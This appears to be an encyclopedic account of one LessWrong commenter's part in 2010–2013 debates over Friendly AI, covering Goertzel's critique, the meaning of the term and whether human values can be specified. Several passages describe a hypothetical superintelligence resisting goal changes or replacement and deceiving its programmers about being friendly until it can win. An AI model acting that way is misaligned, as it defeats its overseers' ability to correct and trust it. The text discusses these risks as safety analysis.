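# TheOtherDave's LessWrong comments on Friendly AI and AI risk, 2010–2013

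## TheOtherDave and the Friendly AI argument on LessWrong

TheOtherDave is the username of a prolific commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum about human reasoning that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Their comments run from about 2010 to May 2017, and most of their exchanges about AI date from the first few of those years. Everything they wrote on the site was a reply to someone, except for two posts that were not about AI. One was a link about making money from tools against akrasia, the habit of not doing what one has decided to do, and the other discussed the forum's fondness for the word "rational".

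Replies are easy to misread on their own. Under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's essay about a wish-granting machine, another reader suggested to TheOtherDave that a person with coherent, stable and self-consistent preferences should be fine. TheOtherDave answered "Yes, absolutely," but added that their own preferences were none of those things, which was probably what had worried them in the first place. Without that addition, the answer could suggest they were confident that wishing is safe.

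A late exchange about politics shows another way to misread TheOtherDave's comments. A commenter asked why LessWrong had a settled view on religion but avoided political ideology. TheOtherDave replied that the forum had no settled view on the best brand of car either, but nobody banned discussing cars because those discussions stay civil. They then stated what they thought the commenter's real complaint was (that the site endorsed atheism, and that saying so openly would lose votes) and asked whether they had understood it. Much of a TheOtherDave comment can be a restatement of someone else's position, offered for correction, and quoting it as TheOtherDave's own opinion misattributes it. Many archived copies of the AI threads also omit commenters' names, so a remark can be attributed to TheOtherDave only where the name appears beside it or another commenter mentions it.

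### The argument everyone was debating

Much of the AI discussion on LessWrong concerned the work of the Singularity Institute, which commenters shortened to SIAI or SI and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, introduce it as a non-profit that studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can reason across many subjects as people do. The institute had developed around Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce a benevolent AI, and to work out how its psychology would differ from a human's. A Friendly AI, with a capital F, is roughly a very powerful AI whose goals make its effects good for humanity, though commenters argued in 2012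 over exactly what the term covered. An Unfriendly AI is an equally powerful one whose goals are not good for humanity, whether or not anyone meant harm.

The case for treating Friendly AI as urgent rests on four premises.

1. An AI may gain power very quickly. Once it can improve its own design, each improvement makes the next one easier, and it could pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence (far better than any human at reaching goals in nearly every domain) before people can react. LessWrong commenters called this a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM".
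2. Its goals then become fixed. Whatever the system is aiming at when it comes to understand and rewrite itself, it will go on aiming at.
3. Human values are complex, and intelligence does not produce them by itself.
4. A system with that much power, optimizing for almost any goal that leaves out part of what humans value, will destroy the part left out.

If all four hold, then an AGI whose builders have not deliberately got its goals right will probably end in catastrophe.

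The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. A utility function defines this goal precisely by assigning a number to every possible outcome, in this case the number of paperclips it contains. For each action, the system multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. It therefore ranks a universe with a trillion paperclips and a thriving civilisation below one with a trillion and one paperclips and nobody alive.

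The first premise is that the machine will improve itself. If it started out running a paperclip factory, it would rewrite its software to plan production better, and the better planner would find further improvements in both hardware and software. The second premise is that it will keep its original goal. If it considered replacing paperclips with some worthier goal, it would have to judge the change by the goal it has now. A future self that cared about poetry would make fewer paperclips, so the machine would reject the change and try to stop anyone else from making it.

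The third premise combines two claims that people often conflate. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The maximizer could understand human ethics perfectly well, and use that understanding to predict what people will do, without being motivated to act ethically. The second is complexity of value, the claim that what humans care about has no short description. For example, if the programmers add a rule that humans must stay alive, the machine can satisfy it by keeping them sedated in storage. One LessWrong commenter made both points with a program whose goal was to calculate pi. Most people think it would be stupid to use up a galaxy calculating digits of pi, but that judgement is part of human values, and the program will lack it unless somebody puts it in.

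The fourth premise does not require the maximizer to be malicious. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Yudkowsky explained this as opportunity cost: people are made of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving them alive means making fewer paperclips. He added that such a system would also want to gain resources, improve itself, and persuade its programmers that it was friendly until it was nearly certain of winning. Almost any goal gives a reason to do these things, so replacing paperclips with a more dignified goal does not help much. Caplan, who did not accept the wider case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

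### Goertzel's objection

The best-known challenge of the period came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and was still one of its advisors. He was building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund in 2008. In an October 2010 essay, which the futurist think tank IEET carried on its site, he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

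Goertzel agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could too. But he had not seen an argument that this outcome was "highly likely", though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put one together himself from conversations and scattered online material. It had four parts: a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans; human value is fragile, so a roughly human-like value system might soon turn into something else; hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AI passes a certain level; and a hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably Friendly design will probably end badly.

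He wrote that "the line of argument makes sense, if you accept the premises," but said that he did not accept them. His four answers in the IEET essay vary in confidence. He found the point about random minds "reasonably plausible", but allowed that great intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other minds. He doubted that human value was fragile, since it has changed over the centuries, already takes many forms, and would keep changing alongside AI. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong view on the last premise, and thought the odds would depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to discover by experimenting with early systems.

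Goertzel's reconstruction doesn't separately include the second premise, that the goals become fixed, and this weakens his answer about fragility. Human values have drifted a long way without disaster, but they drifted inside human brains, among people who could object and resist. If an AI's goals become fixed at takeoff, the slow mutual adjustment he was relying on never happens. One LessWrong reader also thought he had misdescribed the worry, which was mainly that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to install a roughly human value system at all, and less that such a system would drift.

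He also objected to the remedy, a proof of safety. Such a proof holds only relative to a theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a mathematically exact goal for the proof to be about. He suspected that any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe system, GOLEM, needed far too much computation to build. These are serious difficulties for the Singularity Institute's programme, but they don't weaken the four premises. A reader who accepts the premises has more reason to worry after learning that no proof is possible.

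Goertzel's plan, in the IEET essay, was to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, study their ethics along with their cognition, and let humanity decide what to do next based on the results. The plan is sensible if takeoff is slow, but if takeoff is fast, one of the experiments might cause an irreversible catastrophe, which is why so much of the dispute returns to the first premise. Goertzel also thought that delaying advanced AI would let people die of diseases it could cure.

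### The reply that the argument was already there

A LessWrong post titled *Ben Goertzel* excerpted the essay, including the line about accepting the premises, and a long dispute followed. One commenter thought it strange to call the argument unwritten when it was simple and direct. They set it out in four steps much like those above, and said that only the first, the hard takeoff, was really speculative. Another reader said the version Goertzel had put together himself matched what they had been reading on LessWrong all along.

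This answers only one of the two complaints. The argument can be stated in a paragraph, as Goertzel had already done, but he had also said that he knew of no careful arguments for its premises, and restating them does not supply any. A second commenter immediately made this point. They said that the case for fixed goals was questionable, that the steps about human values had no impressive technical support, and that plenty of people are moral realists who expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to recognise moral truths and act on them. Goertzel said that people at the institute used to tell him the argument was too complex for anyone to have had time to write it out, so it was odd to hear now that it was too simple to need writing out.

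The commenter who had called the argument simple worked out what Goertzel would have to believe for imprecise goals to be safe. Either human values are an attractor, so that an AI starting anywhere near them drifts toward them before its goals become fixed, or the region of acceptable values is large, so that an AI's values can be far from the centre and still be tolerable. This described the disagreement much more precisely than "robust" and "fragile" had. The commenter called both possibilities articles of faith, but nobody in 2010 had measured the region, and the claim that it is tiny had little more support.

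One commenter sketched a defence of Goertzel's hopeful suggestion without endorsing it. Evolution built human brains out of learning mechanisms that served survival and reproduction, yet some people became hermits, painters and moral philosophers, so perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind adopts abstract ideals. Humans were the only evidence available, and the commenter joked about its statistical weight using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen again as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. One success in one trial gives two-thirds. The commenter called the calculation embarrassingly naive, and it is, because a single case cannot separate the effects of intelligence from those of a primate's social life. Others brought up psychopaths, who can be intelligent without much empathy, and the apes. Humans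 are gentler than chimpanzees and rougher than bonobos, which does not look like a ranking by intelligence. On orthogonality, at least, the sceptics of Goertzel's suggestion had the better argument.

His argument about probability was stronger. The catastrophe happens only if all four premises are true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at about 41 per cent for the whole. That is an appalling risk of human extinction, but it does not make extinction "highly likely". To reach 80 per cent overall, one needs about 95 per cent on each. Several people in the thread said that a far lower probability would still justify research on Friendly AI. One argued that even a 1 per cent risk deserves serious effort, and that this is not "Pascal's mugging", the forum's name for letting a minuscule probability decide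 a question because the imagined stakes are enormous. Another thought 1 per cent was too high by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

In 2010, Goertzel counted the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the informed people who rejected the Scary Idea, and at least one LessWrong reader asked for a reference. In *Superintelligence*, an article named after the Bostrom book it discusses, Goertzel (2015) also responded to Bostrom, who by then was arguing that advanced AI was a potentially major existential risk in need of heavy regulation. That claim is still weaker than the Scary Idea's "highly likely", but it makes Bostrom an awkward example of someone who rejects the idea.

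TheOtherDave joined debates about different parts of the argument. The debate over whether anyone can specify human values for a machine concerns the third premise. The 2012 dispute over the meaning of "Friendly AI" concerns the fourth, since it is partly about how much of human value a goal has to capture before an AI can safely pursue it. The dispute over the Singularity Institute's strategy involves an assumption behind all four premises, that a very powerful AI will pursue goals of its own at all. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky questioned that assumption, but he was more pessimistic than the institute about the institute's remedy, Friendly AI. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes his estimate that even an attempt at Friendly AI that a hundred outstanding experts had checked would have a more than 90 per cent chance of ending as badly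 as an Unfriendly one.

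## The 2012 dispute over what "Friendly AI" means

In May 2012 the LessWrong user ChrisHallquist complained that people arguing about Friendly AI did not agree on what it was. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, ChrisHallquist (2012) asked them to "taboo" the term, which on the forum means to stop using a word and spell out what you mean by it. The post responded to a puzzling remark by Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, who had written in a dialogue with the AI researcher Pei Wang that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". The institute's web page defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, and ChrisHallquist doubted that Muehlhauser thought that idea was incoherent.

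TheOtherDave commented three times under the post. Two of the comments are one line each. In the other, they interpreted a short story by Yudkowsky, and they later corrected that interpretation.

### Four meanings of one term

ChrisHallquist found the term in use with at least four meanings:

- an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity, from the institute's web page;
- an AI "designed to be of low risk", from a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions;
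- an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function", from a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon;
- an AI whose utility function is an ideal extrapolation of human values, or close to it. Neither paper gave this as its definition, but the post argued that it made the best sense of how Muehlhauser and Salamon used the term.

A machine sealed in a vault and never consulted poses little risk, but it also benefits no one. Even with a flawed extrapolation of human values, a machine could still do a great deal of good.

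The Oracle AI paper shows how a shift between two meanings of "friendly" can take the place of an argument. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI of the unrestricted kind, so there would be no need to settle for an oracle. If a team makes its oracle low risk by putting it in a sealed room with a printer and no network connection, that doesn't show whether the team could build a low-risk machine that acts freely in the world, because the room kept the risk low. But if the oracle is safe because its utility function gives it no reason to leave, the team knows how to give a machine a safe goal and could probably do so again without the room. So the conclusion follows if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, but not if it means low risk, which is the paper's stated definition. A reader who accepted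 that definition could end up believing that oracles are a pointless detour without having seen any reason to believe it.

Armstrong replied in the thread that the paper did treat Friendly AI as based on a utility function. The paper said "low risk" because he thought the challenge was surviving a superintelligence, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that." His reply clarifies what the paper meant, but anyone persuaded that human values are complex would dispute that the nice stuff is easy to add.

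Muehlhauser's reply contained a slip of the same kind about "Nanny AI", Goertzel's proposal for a system that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested that Nanny AI might be "FAI-complete", meaning that building one might require solving every problem that a full Friendly AI poses. Muehlhauser now added that a Nanny AI would therefore be a Friendly AI. ChrisHallquist objected that this does not follow. Even if building a Nanny AI requires solving every problem of Friendly AI, the resulting system need not be Friendly. shokwave suggested a simpler reading of the paper, that nannies and oracles are not *always* Friendly. That reading is compatible with the paper's stated definition, and it weakens the case for thinking that Muehlhauser and Salamon had an ideal extrapolation in mind.

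The term had been used inconsistently for about a decade by then. Kaj_Sotala quoted Yudkowsky using it in 2001 for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, and later for the field of knowledge needed to build such AI. Critics often meant something narrower. Goertzel described it in 2002 as "one particular approach" to giving AGI a morality, and Mark Waser complained in 2011 that it relied on an algorithm nobody had discovered. Because the term was used so loosely, a critic of Yudkowsky's design could seem to oppose safe AI, and a defender could answer objections to the design by saying that its aim was desirable.

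### Does every machine have a utility function?

The Muehlhauser and Salamon definition looks narrower than "beneficial" or "low risk" because it admits only systems with a utility function. The commenter timtyler denied that this excludes anything, since a utility function can express the behaviour of any computable agent, including a human. Given a model that predicts what the agent will do, one can assign the predicted action a utility of 1 and every other action 0, so that whatever the agent does counts as maximizing utility. Richard_Kennaway called this a fallacy because the model determines the action before the number is attached, so the number plays no part in the choice. He compared it to sticking a hamburger on his car, which he wrote would not make it a hamburger-based car.

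Manfred offered the counterexample of a machine that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each state had one fixed score and the machine always moved to a higher-scoring state, then U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C), which is impossible. In reply, timtyler wrote a function whose scores depend on the machine's current state. In state A, moving to B scores 1 and everything else scores 0, and the other states work the same way. This reproduces the behaviour only by restating the machine's instructions. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted a *desirable* utility function, so somebody has to be able to inspect it and judge what sort of world it favours. Manfred was right that, for designing a good AI, the function should be about the external world. Requiring a utility function is then a real restriction, and it makes sense to ask, as TheOtherDave went on to do,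 what happens when the designers leave a value out.

### The "Wrong Question"

Muehlhauser explained the "incoherent and impossible" remark with an example. He supposed that the only way to get a superintelligence that benefits humanity is something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He also supposed that nobody ever makes sense of the idea of combining and extrapolating human values. Asking whether we can "extrapolate the coherent convergence of human values", he wrote, sounds suspiciously like a Wrong Question, the forum's name for a question that has no answer because it rests on a confusion. He added that there might be a Right Question nearby, but that people were still too confused philosophically to know what the words could usefully mean.

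TheOtherDave quoted the passage and added one line: "(Dances the Dance of Endorsement )". They gave no reasons, so the comment is evidence only of what they thought. Their quotation begins at the Wrong Question and omits the preceding supposition that something like CEV is the only route to a beneficial superintelligence. So they endorsed the view that the question about extrapolating values is probably confused, but not the further idea that Friendly AI may be impossible.

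That supposition is the weak point in Muehlhauser's example. Confusion about extrapolated values implies confusion about "beneficial to humanity" only if there is no other way to understand benefit. ChrisHallquist asked whether Muehlhauser meant that we might be confused about "beneficial to humanity" itself, and Muehlhauser did not reply in the thread. People could recognise the eradication of smallpox as a benefit without a theory of what humanity would want on reflection. The supposition is more plausible for a superintelligence, which could bring about futures on which people have no settled judgement.

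A separate argument in the thread helps distinguish "incoherent" from "impossible". PhilGoetz objected that the term's rhetorical purpose was to get people to agree that Friendly AI is a good thing before they know what it means. fubarobfusco answered that this is unavoidable with any algorithm nobody has yet, because knowing exactly what "quicksort" (a standard method of sorting a list) means amounts to knowing how to quicksort. PhilGoetz replied that "Friendly AI" corresponds to what one would *like* from quicksort. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could meaningfully say that they wanted to find out how to build a Friendly AI. fubarobfusco then brought up the halting problem. Someone could once have set out to write a program that decides whether any given program will eventually stop, and could have described its inputs and outputs, so the goal was coherent even though no such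 program can exist. The confusion that TheOtherDave agreed about comes earlier. If nobody can say what an extrapolation of human values is supposed to produce, nobody can prove that it can't be done, either.

### Would a "good enough" AI do?

TheOtherDave's longest comment answered Giles, who took a Friendly AI to be a really powerful maximizer with a specified and desirable utility function. Giles wondered whether that function had to be an ideal extrapolation of our values or just "good enough", and whether good enough would count only if the AI allowed people to upgrade it later. The AI's makers would have to provide for upgrades explicitly, since a maximizer normally tries to suppress competitors with different utility functions.

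TheOtherDave said that they ordinarily tried "to stay out of the exegesis business", but added that Yudkowsky's failed utopia story seemed to suggest that "good enough" was not compatible with his goal. In the story, *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a programmer builds an AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions, including one against tampering with human minds. Within about three hours it becomes vastly powerful. It stops people ageing and prevents lethal violence. It also concludes that men and women cannot make each other as happy as specially designed partners could, so it moves the men to Mars and the women somewhere far away, and creates new companions for each. The AI knows that people would have wanted it programmed differently, but its programming does not make it care. One precaution shuts it down once 90 per cent of humanity wants it dead, which happens almost at once.

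TheOtherDave remembered Yudkowsky agreeing, in the comments on the story, that the change was a net improvement on the world as it is. But the designers had left out some value. It might be a preference for existing relationships over new and otherwise better ones, a preference for relationships with humans over those with beings made for the purpose, or something else. TheOtherDave thought it important that the story leaves this unclear, and took the moral to be that we ought to prefer that nobody run such an optimizer.

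Giles found Yudkowsky's comment, which said he would probably press a button that instantly swapped our world for the one in the story, because people are dying now and the new world would allow more time to work on "FAI 2.0". Yudkowsky added that the scenario was not meant to be probable or attainable: "most programmers this stupid just kill you, I think." Giles inferred that Yudkowsky would rather run such an optimizer than continue with business as usual, though this did not mean it deserved the label "Friendly".

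TheOtherDave left the original comment standing and added a correction below it. They wrote that their memory had been wrong and that someone had "actually bothered to do the research". The objection was to the process that led to the optimizer. In most worlds where people follow that process, the result is worse than the status quo, unlike in the world Yudkowsky described. TheOtherDave added that they avoided exegesis because of mistakes like this one.

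The corrected argument is sound as far as it goes, and some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show why. Let the status quo be worth 0, the failed utopia +20 and human extinction −100. Suppose careless programmers have a 5 per cent chance of producing the failed utopia and otherwise kill everyone. The value of letting them try is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.

Pressing Yudkowsky's button is worth +20 because it guarantees the lucky outcome. So it is consistent to press the button and also try to stop the programmers. With these values, their attempt would beat the status quo only if it had more than about an 83 per cent chance of producing the failed utopia.

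But the status quo may not be worth 0. By the Singularity Institute's reasoning, business as usual probably ends with somebody building an Unfriendly AI. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the status quo is worth −50, and the careless programmers need only about a 42 per cent chance of success to match it. If it is 90 per cent, they need about an 8 per cent chance of success. The prospect of a properly Friendly AI later would raise these thresholds. In the correction, TheOtherDave compares the process with the status quo without specifying what the status quo contains. Someone pessimistic enough about the alternatives could therefore accept the correction and still favour the gamble.

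The correction also changes the answer to Giles. The story gives no reason to refuse a good-enough AI if one were available. If it has any lesson about policy, it is that *aiming* for good enough is a bad idea. That depends on how often a near miss kills everyone, for which Yudkowsky offered only an "I think". Giles's point about upgrades also matters. Yudkowsky found the failed utopia acceptable partly because people would have time to try again, and in the story they can do so because the AI has shut itself down. An equally generous AI that stayed in charge and resisted replacement would be much worse.

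### Knowing it when we see it

Grognor thought it was premature to demand a one-sentence definition and proposed using "I know it when I see it" for the time being. David_Gerard doubted that people would know a Friendly AI when they saw one. He wrote that humans themselves don't qualify as a human-friendly intelligence, or there would be no danger of their creating an Unfriendly AI. He thought people might recognise that something is *not* Friendly, but that recognising Friendliness is a different skill. Grognor agreed, but thought the "I know it when I see it" standard was the best that non-experts had.

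Gerard's example works better against some of the definitions than others. Humans are not low risk. But people could build an Unfriendly AI out of ignorance while wishing everyone well, so the danger he mentions shows that they are unreliable but does not show that their goals are bad. The Muehlhauser and Salamon definition requires stability, and TheOtherDave would fail that test by their own account, having described their preferences as neither coherent nor stable in a comment on Yudkowsky's wish-machine essay. None of this settles what a well-meaning person would do with a superintelligence's power, which is the comparison that matters most for AI. Even Gerard's modest hope of recognising failures may be too optimistic, since Yudkowsky wrote a story about a failure and then said he would probably choose that outcome over the present.

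Grognor had also written that there was "no doubt" that Yudkowsky's team had made some progress in understanding the problem. Vaniver replied that there is always doubt, and Grognor asked whether every confident statement now needed a disclaimer. TheOtherDave answered in a third comment, "It might be sufficient to simply avoid explicit expressions of certainty." One copy of *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* omits the commenters' names, but Vaniver credits the suggestion to "OtherDave" in the next comment.

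Vaniver called TheOtherDave's suggestion a good one but said the original objection had been more than pedantry, because people must identify a problem before they can understand it. People who still need to taboo "Friendly AI" may not have identified theirs. The dispute was therefore about whether the team had made progress. TheOtherDave's advice would have improved Grognor's sentence, but Grognor would still have needed evidence of that progress.

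## Whether human values can be specified for a machine

People who agree on what a Friendly AI should do still have to express that as a goal a machine can follow. In a 2007 essay about a wish-granting device, Yudkowsky argues that no short description of what we want is safe to use. TheOtherDave commented on the essay and later identified a difficulty that its solution doesn't remove.

### The Outcome Pump

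The device in the essay, the Outcome Pump, has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If a user sets it to accept only heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, which makes some futures likelier without requiring any of them. If outcome *i* has an ordinary probability pᵢ and a reset probability rᵢ, its new probability is proportional to

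pᵢ × (1 − rᵢ).

If a reset follows heads 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, the weights for a fair coin are 0.005 for heads and 0.495 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

In the essay, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up their mother's photograph, lets the scanners pick out her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain when pressed and is supposed to rule out futures the user would regret. But it doesn't rule out futures in which the user can't press it, and a burning beam kills them before they reach it.

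An example with invented numbers shows how the Pump can make the explosion the most likely outcome. Suppose that without the Pump there is a 5 per cent chance that a firefighter carries the mother 20 metres clear, and a 0.01 per cent chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays inside. The user sets the chance of avoiding a reset at one in a billion if she stays inside, one in a million at 20 metres and one in a hundred at 100 metres. Multiplying each outcome's original probability by its chance of avoiding a reset gives weights of about 10⁻⁹ for staying inside, 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the rescue and 10⁻⁶ for the explosion. The explosion now happens about 95 per cent of the time, although the rescue was originally 500 times as likely.

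Forbidding explosions doesn't help much. In the essay, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could add more rules about her health, whether the rescue traumatizes her, or whether the family dog may die fetching help. Each rule records one more judgement the user would have made anyway, and nobody can foresee every judgement a strange enough future will require. The essay concludes that a wish is safe only if the device shares all the values that led the user to make it. Those values have a finite description, but it is probably long.

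The example is persuasive partly because the reward for distance has no upper limit. If the user stops rewarding distance beyond 20 metres, the explosion gets the same one-in-a-million setting as the rescue, and with the numbers above the rescue happens about 98 per cent of the time. This works because people usually leave burning buildings in ordinary ways. If fire has cut off every exit, the Pump picks the least improbable means of getting a body 20 metres from the centre, and the goal still doesn't require the body to be alive. A wish to end ageing or war has the same problem, because there is no ordinary way to fulfil it.

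Even a device that shared all the user's values could go wrong for someone like TheOtherDave, whose preferences, by their own account in 2016, were not coherent, stable or self-consistent. Someone might prefer a flat to a house, the house to a boat, and the boat to the flat. A device that satisfies each preference as it comes up will move them in a circle forever, and they will be willing to pay for every move. If their preferences change over time, the device has to choose between what they wanted when they made the wish and what they will want when they live with the result. It may even change what they want, if that is the easiest way to satisfy them.

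The essay's difficulty is that a description of human values would be long, though it could still be correct. TheOtherDave raises the worse problem that there may be no single correct description. This fits with their endorsement of the view that asking for humanity's extrapolated values is a "Wrong Question". The problem isn't always insurmountable, since a person with very muddled values can still be quite clear that they don't want their mother blown up. But a superintelligence could offer people choices far outside their experience, where the muddle would matter more.

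### Defining a paperclip

In a thread about the range of possible minds, one commenter wrote that the only really hard part of making a superintelligent paperclip maximizer was the superintelligence. Another, who had been working at the Singularity Institute for a year, thought human values might be easier to specify than paperclips, because an AI can look back at the process that created it and find humans there, but has no built-in concepts of shape or material.

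This commenter put the claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description. That length depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object, so theorists can often ignore the choice. But that amount can easily reverse a comparison between two objects. A language with "human" built in gives human values a short description, and one with "bent steel wire" built in does the same for paperclips. When someone guessed that the shape of a paperclip would take about a hundred bytes, the reply was "A hundred bytes in what language?" The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that human values are simpler.

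Someone then wrote out a recipe for a paperclip, which was to take 10 centimetres of steel wire and bend three stretches of it (from 2 to 2.5, 2.75 to 3.25 and 5.25 to 5.75 centimetres) into half-circles, all in the same direction, to form an inward spiral. The recipe doesn't produce a paperclip. The first two half-circles are the same size and only a quarter of a centimetre apart, so the second brings the wire back onto its own first stretch. A reader who knows what a paperclip looks like will picture one anyway, correcting the mistake without noticing it.

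A better definition had a computer find the 10,000 most similar paperclips in a sample of a million from different manufacturers. A new object is a paperclip if it is closer to one of these, on every dimension the computer measures, than another member of the group is. The commenter who proposed it called it very easy and said that it required no human values. The respondent applied the same procedure to a million people from different continents. Anyone too unlike the most typical 10,000 would not count as a person, and the respondent remarked that the procedure was already setting off alarms about majoritarianism.

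The commenter who wrote the definition replied that "TheOtherDave got it right". The definition was only supposed to pick out some of the things we would call paperclips, and it didn't matter if it missed others. Copies of this thread omit the names, but only one other comment in the exchange makes that point, so it is almost certainly TheOtherDave's. After considering a staple, a one-pound figurine of a paperclip, and a directory on a computer as borderline cases, TheOtherDave argues that paperclips seem easy to define because few of the differences between candidates matter to us, and that which ones matter depends on human values. A category that leaves out some paperclips is good enough, but one that leaves out some humans is not, because "we care a lot about that, at least sometimes."

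So the definition works without listing human values, but people needed their values to judge that its errors were harmless. The manufacturers had also done much of the work of defining a paperclip by producing a million objects that people already accept as paperclips.

The definition's author didn't mind the version for persons either, as long as nobody used it to establish that something is *not* a person. That condition is hard to keep once the definition is part of a goal. A machine that protects whatever meets the definition and uses everything else as raw material would also use anyone the definition misses, even if the programmers always regarded it as incomplete. The definition could also count things that aren't people. It lets the machine choose which dimensions to measure, and a machine that measured only outward appearance could fill a planet with lifelike dummies.

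A correct definition also has to persist when the machine changes its own code. One commenter thought that a well-understood goal could simply be hardcoded, and another that a machine would never edit its goal because doing so would work against the goal. A third pointed out that this depends on how the machine compares its present utility function, U_b, with a possible replacement, U_a. It should judge a switch by whether it would lead to more of what U_b measures. A badly designed machine might instead switch because U_a(x) > U_b(x), meaning that the new function gives the same outcome a higher number. If U_b counts paperclips and U_a counts the atoms in them, U_a always gives the higher number. The premise that an AI's goals become fixed therefore depends on the AI making this comparison correctly.

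### Reading values off people

A machine might be able to work out human values by studying people, even if nobody can write those values down. TheOtherDave argued about this with another commenter, eli_sennesh. According to one participant's recap, ialdabaoth had asked what would happen if someone implemented a Friendly AI incorrectly and it did damage. eli_sennesh said that wouldn't happen, because an algorithm would reverse-engineer people's values from their brains and the AI would implement the result. TheOtherDave replied that having an algorithm produce the specification doesn't mean the results will be good, and eli_sennesh insisted that it does. A defender of formal specification conceded that it would bring safety only after decades of hard preparatory work.

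TheOtherDave was right about this. Somebody has to specify what the algorithm should count as a value, and if they get that wrong, the algorithm will apply the mistake to every brain it examines.

PhilGoetz, who had also objected to the rhetoric of the term "Friendly AI", doubted that human values could supply a Friendly utility function. In May 2012 he collected his objections to the Singularity Institute's approach, particularly to CEV, in one post. He presented them as support for Karnofsky's view that an AI built to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. But as one reader noted, Karnofsky's argument was different. He doubted that people could safely implement a Friendly utility function even if they had one.

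Goetz argued that there is no principled way to separate human values from human errors. If someone keeps losing at chess, an algorithm could conclude that they want to win but play badly, or that they want to lose and are succeeding. Their moves alone don't show which is true. We choose the first explanation because we already know something about people. A brain scan would add evidence, but the algorithm would still need a rule for telling which parts of the brain hold a goal and which produce mistakes in pursuing it.

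Time discounting, the habit of giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive, is a harder case. According to Goetz, Yudkowsky had suggested using human values without it. If someone's concern for the future shrinks by 5 per cent a year, a benefit of 100 in fifty years is worth

100 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7

to them today, so they would rather have 10 now. Without the discount, they should wait for the 100. Yudkowsky's suggestion treats the discount as a setting that can change while the values stay the same. Goetz replied that such settings *are* values, and in this example he has a point, because changing the setting reverses the person's choice. Some people do regard their own impatience as a mistake, though, and for them the correction comes from their own values.

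Goetz also denied that human values divide into final ones, which people hold for their own sake, and instrumental ones, which serve something else. Extrapolation relies on that division. If people want money only for what it buys, a well-informed AI can provide the goods without the money, but if some people have come to want money for itself, doing so takes away something they value. Goetz thought the brain stores values as connection strengths in a network with no top or bottom, so nothing in it marks a value as final. One reader answered that the division applies to any goal-directed agent, however it works inside. That may be true of an ideal agent, but it doesn't show which of a particular person's values are final.

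Even if each person's values were clear, an AI serving everyone would have to combine them. Goetz argued from a model neural network that averaging several value systems gives a result with more internal conflict than any of the originals. With ordinary utility functions, the result is milder. For two people,

max ½(U₁ + U₂) ≤ ½(max U₁ + max U₂),

so the best compromise leaves them, on average, no better off than if each could have their own favourite outcome. But the average is still a utility function. It gives every outcome a single number, so it can't prefer things in a circle. Averaging brings disappointment, which people who share a planet have to put up with anyway.

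Most LessWrong readers would also hate to see some of the values to be combined put into effect. Goetz wrote that a majority of people thought women should not have full rights and that homosexuals should be killed or severely persecuted, and that these were real values which more information would not change. One reader replied that many people hold such views partly because they believe a god commands them, so correcting a false belief could change the value. That is probably true in many cases, but not all. Another reader gave the example of an intelligent, well-informed psychopath, whose values would stay different however long they reflected. Giving such people their own region doesn't solve the problem either because, as a third reader pointed out, someone who prefers that nobody be tortured is not satisfied by torture that happens out of sight.

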